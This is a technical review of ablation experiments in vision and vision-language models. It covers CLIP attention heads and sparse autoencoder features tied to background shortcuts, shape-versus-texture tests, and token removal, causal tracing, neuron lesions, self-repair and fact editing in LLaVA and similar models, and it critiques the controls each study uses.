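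$$M_{img}(I) = \sum_{l,h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} \;+\; \text{MLP outputs} \;+\; \text{the starting value}$$

Here $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes from patch $i$. Each term is a list of numbers in the same space as the text representations, so it can be compared with a sentence in the same way as the representation of a whole picture.

In ViT-L, replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the early attention layers also made little difference. Almost all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads.

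Gandelsman and colleagues next described each of these heads in words. They had ChatGPT write 3,498 general descriptions of images. For each head, their algorithm finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then subtracts that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and another's with "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station". Sixty descriptions per head captured most of what the heads contribute. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its descriptions and replaced the rest with its average, ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%.

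The labels depend on judgement, because a person reads each list and decides whether the head has a role. Many lists are mixed, such as that of a head in layer 21 with both "Quiet rural farmhouse" and "thrilling motorsport race" in its top five. Even a consistent list can suggest too narrow a role. One head responds to geographical location, but when its output points towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", the contribution comes from the patches that show the Eiffel Tower, which is a foreground object as well as a clue to the place.

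### Ablating the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues marked every head whose sentences concerned geographical location or the kind of place in the image, and mean-ablated these heads, replacing their direct contributions with their averages. In an invented example, CLIP is shown a landbird by a lake. The heads responding to the bird contribute 3 points towards "landbird", but the location heads responding to the lake contribute 4 towards "waterbird", so CLIP wrongly answers "waterbird". If the location heads' average contribution is only 1 point towards "waterbird", mean ablation leaves "landbird" ahead by 2.

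They tested three sizes of CLIP. The table gives the percentage accuracy in each group before and after the ablation. For comparison, they also ablated ten random heads five times and reported the best result.

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
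| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

Removing the location heads from ViT-L raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, but the best of five random ablations raised it by 10. With only two labels, any change that makes the model slightly more likely to answer "landbird" helps with landbirds on water, even if the change has nothing to do with water. The location heads therefore account for about 15 points beyond the best random ablation, and for 5 or 6 in the other two models. Using the best of five makes the control strict, but if the ten random heads came from the whole network, most of them were in early layers, where removing a direct contribution changes almost nothing. Ten random heads from the last four layers would be a fairer comparison.

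The worst group suggests that the ablation worked very well in ViT-L and hardly at all in ViT-H, but the four groups together give a different picture. For each kind of bird, one can subtract the accuracy on the mismatched background from the accuracy on the matching one, and then average the two differences. This background gap falls from 37 points to 18 in ViT-B, from 37 to 18 in ViT-L and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H. By this measure, the ablation removed about half of the background's influence in every model. ViT-H gained so little on its worst group because it also has a different problem: it misses many waterbirds even on water. (The random ablations come without group figures, so it is unclear how much of the halving is specific to the location heads.)

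Half of the background's influence remains, which is a lot if the aim was to remove the shortcut. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 92.5% worst-group accuracy for a network trained with randomised backgrounds. The birds alone are therefore usually enough to classify the images, and the remaining influence is more likely to come from the method than from the images. Gandelsman and colleagues changed only what each head adds directly to the final sum. Later layers still received the head's original output and could pass on information about the background. They name these indirect effects as a limitation.

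This shortcut is no low-level cue: the ablation removed some of CLIP's learned knowledge of places, and its answers about birds improved.

### Heads for the background and heads for the link

Yeo and colleagues repeated this ablation on the same three sizes of CLIP. Their starting figures differ somewhat, but worst-group accuracy again rose in all three models, by 12.6, 17.3 and 8.4 points from smallest to largest. They also tried it on CounterAnimal, which divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy and a hard set by background. Accuracy on the hard set fell in all three models, by 3.6 points in ViT-L. Removing the location heads should have helped there too if they carried only misleading information about the background, so they probably also help the models recognise animals, as the Eiffel Tower example would suggest.

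Their own method doesn't use descriptions to find the heads that respond to the background. It compares the mismatched pictures that CLIP gets wrong with the mismatched pictures it gets right. When CLIP is wrong, the background has presumably outweighed the bird, so the heads that stand out in the errors are suspected of responding to the background. On ViT-L, the complete method raises worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 74.6%, but not through ablation alone. After ablating the suspected heads, it also amplifies the output of the heads that respond to the bird, using differences between waterbirds and landbirds written by GPT-4o. Ablation alone improved on the intact model but did less than this second step, and the same two steps applied to random heads did poorly.

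Yeo and colleagues also ran a test that matters more for interpreting ablations. They asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird, and used the same kind of comparison to find the heads that contribute to that answer. These were different from the heads they first suspected. Removing them made CLIP much worse at naming the background, while removing the suspected heads did far less harm. Removing the suspected heads also had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the suspected heads represent the association between bird and background, rather than either one by itself.

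The conclusion is appealing, and the second task is the kind of control that most shortcut studies lack. But the conclusion rests partly on a small drop in performance at naming the background, and redundancy can also cause a small drop. The suspect heads might carry plain information about the background that other heads also carry. Removing them would then barely affect naming the background but could still change close decisions about the bird. Ablating both sets of heads together would help distinguish the two explanations.

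Yeo and colleagues found no such division for gender. In pictures of people at work, the same heads carried gender and linked it to an occupation. The researchers suggest this may be because a background fills much of the picture, while gender is a property of the person and takes up less of it.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A head is a large part to remove, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. An autoencoder is a small separate network, trained to reproduce the activity $x$ at one point in the model as a sum of learned directions $n_j$:

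$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every input. The number $f_j(x)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present, and training keeps most of these numbers at or near zero, so only a few features describe any one input. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder with 49,152 features to describe activity consisting of 768 numbers. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as water or blond hair. To ablate a feature, they set $f_j$ to zero and run the rest of the model on the altered activity. Unlike the ablation by Gandelsman and colleagues, this also changes the input to every later layer.

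Joseph and colleagues selected features that were more active on training pictures with the shortcut than on those without it. They used the validation pictures to choose the minimum difference, under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for higher accuracy both overall and in the worst group. The relaxed rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. They tested the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to tell men from women, and the shortcut is blond hair.

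| Worst-group accuracy | Intact | Strict rule, best layer | Relaxed rule, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.6% |
| CelebA | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |

The percentages in their results move in steps of about 0.16 points on Waterbirds and 0.56 on CelebA, which implies worst groups of about 640 and 180 pictures. Under the strict rule, the net gain is 14 more birds and 6 more faces classified correctly. The relaxed rule gains 91 birds, which is much harder to dismiss, but nearly two thirds of the worst group are still misclassified. These are the best results among twelve layers and several autoencoders, and some of the other combinations lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

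Removing random features never moved the Waterbirds figure outside the range from 22.12% to 22.59%, although the random sets had just as many chances to do so by luck. Joseph and colleagues take this to confirm that they found the relevant features. However, random features are a weak control in a sparse autoencoder. Only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features were active on a typical image patch, so almost all the features in a random set are already at zero there, and removing those changes nothing. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same problem. Removing the 50 features that mattered most to a probe for actions lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. A better control would use features that are active as often and as strongly as the targeted ones.

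The method worked better against a cruder shortcut. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP often answers "tiger". Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features, about 1% of the total, that were more active on pictures with such writing. Accuracy on three collections of these pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the results on their other two datasets: a land or water background is diffuse and soon gets mixed with other information, while something local, like blond hair, stays separable until later layers.

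Naming a feature is as uncertain as naming a head. People usually name a feature by looking at the pictures or patches on which it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this method in CLIP by starting from a blank picture and restoring patches one at a time. The feature's activity returned much faster when the first patches restored were those that an attribution method had identified as causes than when they were those on which the feature was active. A feature that is active on a bird may therefore depend on the lake around it.

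### Shape, texture and the design of the test

Researchers can also leave the model intact and change the picture. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to give one object the surface of another, and recorded which of the two objects a network classified the picture as. For a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. People mostly go by shape in such pictures. The experiment convinced many researchers that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, though it also showed that a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures relies on shape.

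Later studies of this kind report a single number, the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

$N_{shape}$ and $N_{texture}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. The formula excludes answers that match neither, so a network that names the shape in 20 pictures out of 1,000, the texture in 10 and something irrelevant in the other 970 gets a shape bias of 67%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), which gives this formula, also shows pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from.

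Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made the same complaint and added two more. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains more texture than shape. And the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also objected to the idea of the test, because a network that follows texture when the two cues conflict may still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs.

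The researchers weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 pictures into 16 categories, this time with written category names on the buttons. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

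| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture.

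The two columns for shape and texture are not quite comparable, however, because the manipulations differ in strength. By the measurements of Burgert and colleagues, a 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% may simply reflect this. The shuffle result is convincing even without the comparison. Shuffling leaves texture within the squares untouched, so a network that needed only texture should have done well, and the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. (The new edges between squares may have confused it too, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.)

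The two papers differ in their questions as much as in their answers. The 2018 test measured which cue a network follows when two conflict, and the 2025 test measured which cue it can do without. A basic ResNet-50 can classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, and still misclassify most photographs once their local shapes are removed. Neither test covers every cue. CLIP's results are the closest to people's in the table, yet two of the three CLIP models that Gandelsman and colleagues tested misclassified most landbirds pictured on water.

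### Changing the picture and the model together

To claim that the background influences a model through certain heads, a researcher needs to suppress the background and ablate those heads on the same pictures. Suppressing a cue in the picture shows that the model relies on it, but doesn't identify which parts of the model use it. Ablation can show that the model relies on a particular part, but other evidence is needed to tell which cue that part responds to.

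*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* alters both the picture and the model. In the picture, it blurs the patch where a feature is most active, or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compares the effect with that of blurring a random patch or block. Blurring is gentler than painting the patch over in one colour, which would add sharp edges. The paper also records how active the feature is after the blur, which directly connects the patch to the feature. In the model, it suppresses the feature itself.

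Waterbirds suits this experiment because the program that pastes in the birds is public, so anyone can put the same bird on a new background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher takes pictures of landbirds on water, makes a second version of each with a plain background, and runs both versions through CLIP, once with random heads ablated and once with location heads ablated.

| | On water | On a plain backdrop | Cost of the water |
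|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads ablated | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Location heads ablated, first possible result | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| Location heads ablated, second possible result | 66% | 71% | 5 points |

In the first case, removing the location heads raises accuracy by 24 points on water and makes no difference on the plain backdrop, as expected if the heads carried the background and little else. In the second case, the gain on water is only 16 points, but the ablation removes just as much of the water's influence, which now lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 30. The gain is smaller because the heads also helped to recognise the bird, so removing them loses 9 points on the plain backdrop. A researcher who tested only the pictures with water might wrongly conclude that these heads matter less to the shortcut. The drop on CounterAnimal suggests that CLIP's real location heads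 are closer to the second case.

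## Removing image tokens and layers from vision-language models

CLIP can only compare a picture with phrases it is given. The vision-language model LLaVA can answer open questions because it combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, and either part could hold knowledge about an object. If LLaVA is given a photograph of the Space Needle and correctly answers that the tower is in Seattle, the language model may have supplied the city, or the encoder may already have passed on something close to "Seattle". Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart by removing image tokens and by damaging and restoring layers of the language model.

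### From patches to an answer

LLaVA 1.5, the model in many of these experiments, turns a picture into 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. These pass through the adapter and enter the language model ahead of the question. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the image tokens cannot depend on the question. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activity at the last position of the prompt, which can use information from all positions.

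Information about a building in the picture can reach the last position directly from the image tokens or through the words "this building" in the question. An ablation that blocks only one of these routes may have little effect.

### Removing the tokens that cover an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether information about an object stays in the tokens that cover it. They chose photographs with one small object of the kind being tested and replaced the object's tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They asked the model to describe the picture, to say whether the object was there, or to answer a question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

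| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest gradient scores (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random (250) | 24% | 0% | 17% |

The gradient scores estimate how much each token contributes to the answer "Yes", so replacing the highest-scoring tokens is a much harder control than replacing random ones. Replacing the object tokens and their neighbours still did more damage than replacing a larger number of high-scoring tokens. Neo and colleagues also replaced the few background tokens with unusually large activity, which earlier work suggested might summarise the whole picture. This changed at most 5% of the answers.

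All the percentages in the first two columns are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they appear to come from about 40 pictures, although the full dataset has 4,318. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, seem to come from several hundred pictures for the yes-or-no question, and they show the same pattern more strongly. Removing the object's tokens and their neighbours changed 86% of answers, while removing the 40 tokens with the highest gradient scores changed 27%.

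Replacing about 21 neighbouring tokens along with the object's own more than doubled the damage on every task, whereas replacing 20 random tokens caused almost none. The encoder's attention heads move information between patches, so some information about the object has probably spread to adjacent tokens before the language model receives them. The surroundings could also provide clues. Replacing only the neighbours would help separate these explanations.

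The choice of pictures limits what the experiment can show about stored knowledge. A model may report a pillow on a bed even when noise covers the pillow, because beds usually have pillows. Neo and colleagues excluded such cases by keeping only pictures in which the model recognised the object normally but missed it under noise. This makes sense for locating visual information, but the result then applies only to objects the model had to see, not to those it could have inferred from knowing what usually occurs together.

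Later papers apply the method to other tasks. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing object tokens harmed the performance of three further models more than replacing equal numbers of random or high-gradient tokens. It also reports that replacing object tokens harmed the models' ability to locate objects more than their ability to identify them. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies the same replacement to questions about the relative positions of two objects, again with a random-token control.

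### How the object reaches the answer

Removing an object's tokens removes its colour, texture, outline and identity together. To see when the identity becomes readable, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into a word as if it came from the last layer. In LLaVA 1.5, the image tokens do not decode into meaningful words when they leave the adapter, but many of them do in deeper layers. In the best layer for each of 170 pictures, 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its correct name, and this layer was usually in the last third of the language model. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%.

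This could mean that the language model recognises the object, or that the encoder has already recognised it and the language model only translates the result into words. The logit lens cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because it misses information that is not yet in the format of the last layer.

Neo and colleagues then left all the tokens in place and blocked attention between some of them. When they stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours, performance on the open questions fell to 82% of its original level with the block in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% with it in every layer. Replacing the same tokens had left only 13% of the correct answers. This suggests that much of the information about the object can reach the last position indirectly, most likely through the words of the question.

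### Restoring one part of a damaged run

Causal tracing reverses the usual ablation test. The experimenter first runs the model normally and records its activity, then corrupts the input so that the right answer becomes unlikely. On a third run, the input is still corrupted, but the experimenter copies in the recorded activity of one part. If the right answer returns, that part's activity was enough to restore it. The measure is

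$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

In a made-up example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 normally, 0.05 after corruption and 0.60 after restoring one layer. The effect of restoring the layer is 0.55, or 73% of the 0.75 drop caused by the corruption.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted this method to factual questions about pictures. Adding noise to all 576 image tokens did so much damage that restoring layers rarely helped, so they corrupted the question instead of the picture. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they changed "Which city is this building located in?" to a question about the Taj Mahal. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 recovered the answer in LLaVA. They ran a similar test on LLaMA, a language model with the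 same architecture, using text-only questions, and there the MLPs in layers 4 to 7 recovered the answer. They also had to restore at least five adjacent layers at once in LLaMA, while a single layer could be enough in LLaVA.

Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts from earlier layers than a language model does, but their corruption allows another explanation. The model no longer says "Seattle" because the corrupted question is about a different building. Restoring an early layer at the corrupted words may only make the question refer to the picture again, and later layers could then retrieve the city as usual. In that case, the early layers matter for working out what "this building" means, and the fact may be stored elsewhere.

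Asking a question without a picture would help show whether an ablation removed a fact or only blocked the path to it from the picture. Suppose a researcher ablates an early layer and LLaVA can no longer name the city from a photograph of the Space Needle. If it still answers "What city is the Space Needle in?", the fact has survived and the ablation has interrupted the path from the picture. If it fails both questions, the layer may be necessary for the fact or for answering any question, which the researcher can check with unrelated questions.

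Basu and colleagues also measured how strongly attention linked different positions. The words that refer to the object contributed most to the last position in layers 16 and 17, roughly matching the middle-to-late layers that Neo and colleagues found. But the two groups disagree about the image tokens. Basu and colleagues found that the last 36 or so contributed most to the question's words, and suggest that these tokens may summarise the picture. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the other image tokens to the last row of them, nothing changed.

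The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The block acted only inside the language model, so it could not affect a summary the encoder had already made. The tasks also differed, since one group asked for facts and the other for object names. Replacing the last 36 tokens on the factual questions would be a more direct test, because a strong attention link does not show that the model needs the information it carries.

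Tracing also does not automatically reveal the circuit that connects the individual causal components it finds, as *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

### Information that is present but unused

A model can contain information about an object without using it for a particular answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, studied this in ten vision-language models, using questions about which quarter of a picture an object is in and whether it is red, blue, white or black. For each quarter or colour, they averaged the model's activity at the word for the object. They then pushed the activity on a new picture from its correct class towards another:

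$$h \leftarrow h + 5\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}})$$

Here $h$ is the activity at the object word in one layer and each $C$ is a class average. If the model uses this information, its answer should move towards the target. Wang and Xu measured how much more often the answer did so than after a push of the same size in a random direction.

With the instruction to answer with only a letter, the push changed spatial answers in all ten models, but only from the middle layers onward. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the rate of answers for the target rose by 15.6 points at layer 16. In the first few layers the push had almost no effect, although earlier research had found spatial information there. (Wang and Xu relied on that research and did not measure separately how readable the information was in each layer.)

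The prompt's wording also made a large difference. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect on the next answer letter nearly vanished in eight of the ten models. When the prompt told the model to describe where it saw the object, the effect was positive in all ten. For colour, the step-by-step prompt removed the effect in every model. An ablation of colour information at the object word could therefore look harmless with one prompt and damaging with another.

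However, "unused" is too strong for some of these results. In InternVL3-8B, the step-by-step prompt stopped the push from changing the highest-scoring letter, but the push still raised the target letter's score. In three models whose next letter hardly changed, pushing towards wrong quarters lowered the accuracy of the full written answer by 13 to 16 points, so the information may have affected later words. A null result is more convincing if the researcher measures answer scores as well as accuracy and lets the model finish its answer.

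The factor of 5 is another concern because it moves the activity five times the normal distance between the classes. The random pushes control for the size of the change, but they do not rule out that such an extreme value activates pathways that ordinary pictures leave idle, as in the networks that Grant and colleagues constructed. The colour questions were also about the colour visible in the picture, so they do not test whether a model has stored an object's usual colour.

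### Four neurons that every answer needs

Some neurons are necessary for almost everything a model does. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked neurons in LLaVA 1.5 by the size of their activity while the model described photographs from ten categories. Removing four of these neurons from the language model, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30, destroyed its output for all ten categories and also when the input was text alone. On dog pictures, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 2.2 to about 14,400.

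Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect, so a random-unit control would not reveal the problem. If a researcher had picked the neurons most active on pictures of dogs and tested the model only on dogs, the result would have looked like a complete and selective loss of knowledge about dogs. Comparing the neurons' activity on dogs with their activity on other pictures would make this mistake less likely, and testing the model's fluency on plain text would expose it.

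Partial damage is harder to recognise. In another part of the same layers, Lu and colleagues had to remove five neurons before the model collapsed completely. As they removed the first four, perplexity barely changed, but the descriptions matched the picture less well and odd fragments such as "archivi" appeared. A test that only checked for the word "dog" could record this damage as a failure to recognise dogs.

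The number of critical neurons depends heavily on the model. InstructBLIP, another vision-language model whose language model is about the same size, collapsed only after at least 1,000 neurons were removed. Removing 1,500 neurons from its more sensitive part made its descriptions of cars collapse but not its descriptions of trains, which could be mistaken for a loss of knowledge about cars.

Damage to the vision encoder had a different effect. In LLaVA, Lu and colleagues had to remove between 17% and 30% of the encoder's neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the text remained fairly fluent. This difference between the encoder and the language model does not show that the language model stores the knowledge about objects, because a model that cannot produce words cannot describe an object even if its encoder has recognised it.

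### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. If two units do the same job, removing one can have little effect because the other still does that job, even if its activity doesn't change. In self-repair, later parts of the network change their activity in response to the ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot have caused the effect.

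The calculation needs two quantities. A part's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the right answer, and the total effect of an ablation is the change in that score once all later layers have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation therefore measures less than half of the head's direct contribution in the intact model.

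Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads from language models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the loss. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from the normalisation step, which divides the running total by a measure of its size. A head that supports the right answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the total. Removing it makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number leaves the remaining contributions larger. This part of self-repair involves no second copy of the knowledge.

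These experiments used only text, but the language model inside a vision-language model has the same kinds of layers and may well behave the same way. Researchers can look for compensation by recording what later layers contribute before and after an ablation. They can also remove only a part's direct contribution to the output, as Gandelsman and colleagues did in CLIP, so that the input to later layers doesn't change and they don't compensate.

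### Locating a fact and editing it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the layers, then used an editing method called ROME to replace it with a false one, changing the weights of one MLP layer at a time.

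Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, were slightly harder to rewrite there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. Except in the last layer, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

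Because rewriting a fact is different from removing it, Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using several editing methods. Tracing still explained at most about 3% more of the variation in edit success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. Tracing may still correctly show where the model's activity carries a fact, but this doesn't determine where editing the weights can change the answer.

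To support their tracing results, which pointed to early layers in LLaVA, Basu and colleagues edited an early MLP layer. This raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions, and editing early layers worked better than editing later ones. But LLaVA had answered these questions wrongly, so the edits mostly supplied answers that the model had failed to give. Their success shows that an early layer is a good place to write a new answer. To show that the layer already stored the old facts, an experiment would have to start with questions that LLaVA answers correctly and remove the facts behind them.

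## Removing word-selective units from a vision-language model

Most of the experiments on LLaVA removed image tokens, whole layers or the most active neurons. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead chose units with a localizer, as Prince and colleagues had done in an image network. They wanted to know whether a vision-language model could lose the ability to read words in pictures but keep its other abilities. They compared this loss to dyslexia, a persistent difficulty with reading that researchers often link to reduced activity in the visual word form area. According to Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, this patch of the left visual cortex responds more strongly to written words than to other things people see, and damage to it causes reading deficits.

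### A localizer and a stopping rule

Honarmand and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-72B pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects, asked it to describe each image, and recorded how its units responded. They ranked the units by the t-statistic for words against the other pictures, so a unit that responded slightly but consistently more to words could rank above one with a larger but erratic difference.

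Honarmand and colleagues then set the highest-ranked units to zero and kept adding more. They measured reading with lexical decision, a task in which the model must classify a string of letters in a picture as a real word, such as "basket", or a pseudoword, such as "cigbert". The items came from ROAR, an online reading test for people. Yeatman, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid online assessment of reading ability*, found that people's scores on lexical decision correlate at 0.91 with their scores on a standard test of word reading. Honarmand and colleagues stopped once the model's accuracy on 400 items fell below 65% (guessing gives 50%), after removing 6.89% of the units.

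This stopping rule guarantees a reading deficit on those 400 items. Removing units in any order, even at random, would eventually push accuracy below 65%. The rule also slightly exaggerates the damage, because the search ends at the first set that scores below 65%, and part of that drop may be luck. The evidence therefore has to come from items and tasks that were not used to choose the units.

Honarmand and colleagues held out 100 ROAR items for this purpose and added two tests of other abilities, RAVEN and the Kempler test. RAVEN has twelve visual puzzles in which the model picks the panel that completes a pattern. In the Kempler test, the model gets a typed sentence, such as one about a dog chasing a girl, and picks which of two pictures matches it.

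### Reading compared with other tasks

The table shows how normalised accuracy changed after Honarmand and colleagues removed either the word-selective units or the same number of random units from the same layers. The p-values come from one-tailed tests for a fall in accuracy, except for the rise on the Kempler test.

| Test | Word-selective units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR, held-out items | −32% (p ≪ 0.01) | −21% (p < 0.003) |
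| RAVEN puzzles | no significant fall (p ≈ 0.75) | −21% (p < 0.004) |
| Kempler sentences | +10% (p ≪ 0.01) | −13% (p < 0.042) |

The targeted lesion lowered the reading score by 32 − 21 = 11 points more than random damage did, so random damage of this size would account for about two thirds of the loss. The two lesions differ more in their effect on the puzzle scores, which only random damage lowered. Random damage lowered the reading and puzzle scores by the same amount, so reading is not simply the more fragile ability, and general damage cannot explain why the targeted lesion impaired only reading. If the researchers had removed more random units until reading fell by 32%, the puzzle scores would presumably have fallen further too.

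A model could plausibly have parts that serve reading and little else. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) followed models through training in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*. They found that the ability to read text in pictures appeared abruptly and late, whereas the ability to understand what pictures show grew gradually from the start.

Removing localized units does not always have a clearly different effect from removing random ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested language models on grammar. Removing the top 0.5% of localized units lowered performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so removing random units did nearly as much harm. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), which compares damaged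 models with stroke patients, found that models with random units damaged matched the patients as well as models with localized units damaged.

Random units may also be the wrong comparison for the puzzles. A random set will probably include some units that every answer depends on, like the four neurons that Lu and colleagues found in LLaVA. Selecting units for their preference for words tends to exclude these, because a unit that responds equally to all pictures has a low t-statistic. Perhaps removing any set of units with a narrow preference would leave puzzle performance intact. Removing an equal number of face-selective units would test this. If that also left reading intact, it would be much harder to attribute the reading loss from removing word-selective units to anything but their preference for words.

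### What the error bars cover

Honarmand and colleagues repeated the lesion with 20 different samples of localizer pictures. Their 95% intervals and p-values describe the variation across these repeats, so the intervals can be narrow even when a test has very few items. The RAVEN test has twelve puzzles, each worth more than 8 percentage points. A model that solves eight has a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 86% for its accuracy on puzzles of this kind in general. Comparing the same puzzles before and after the lesion is more precise, but twelve puzzles are still too few to rule out a moderate loss of reasoning. For 100 reading items, the margin is 9 or 10 points either way, which is small compared with the fall in reading.

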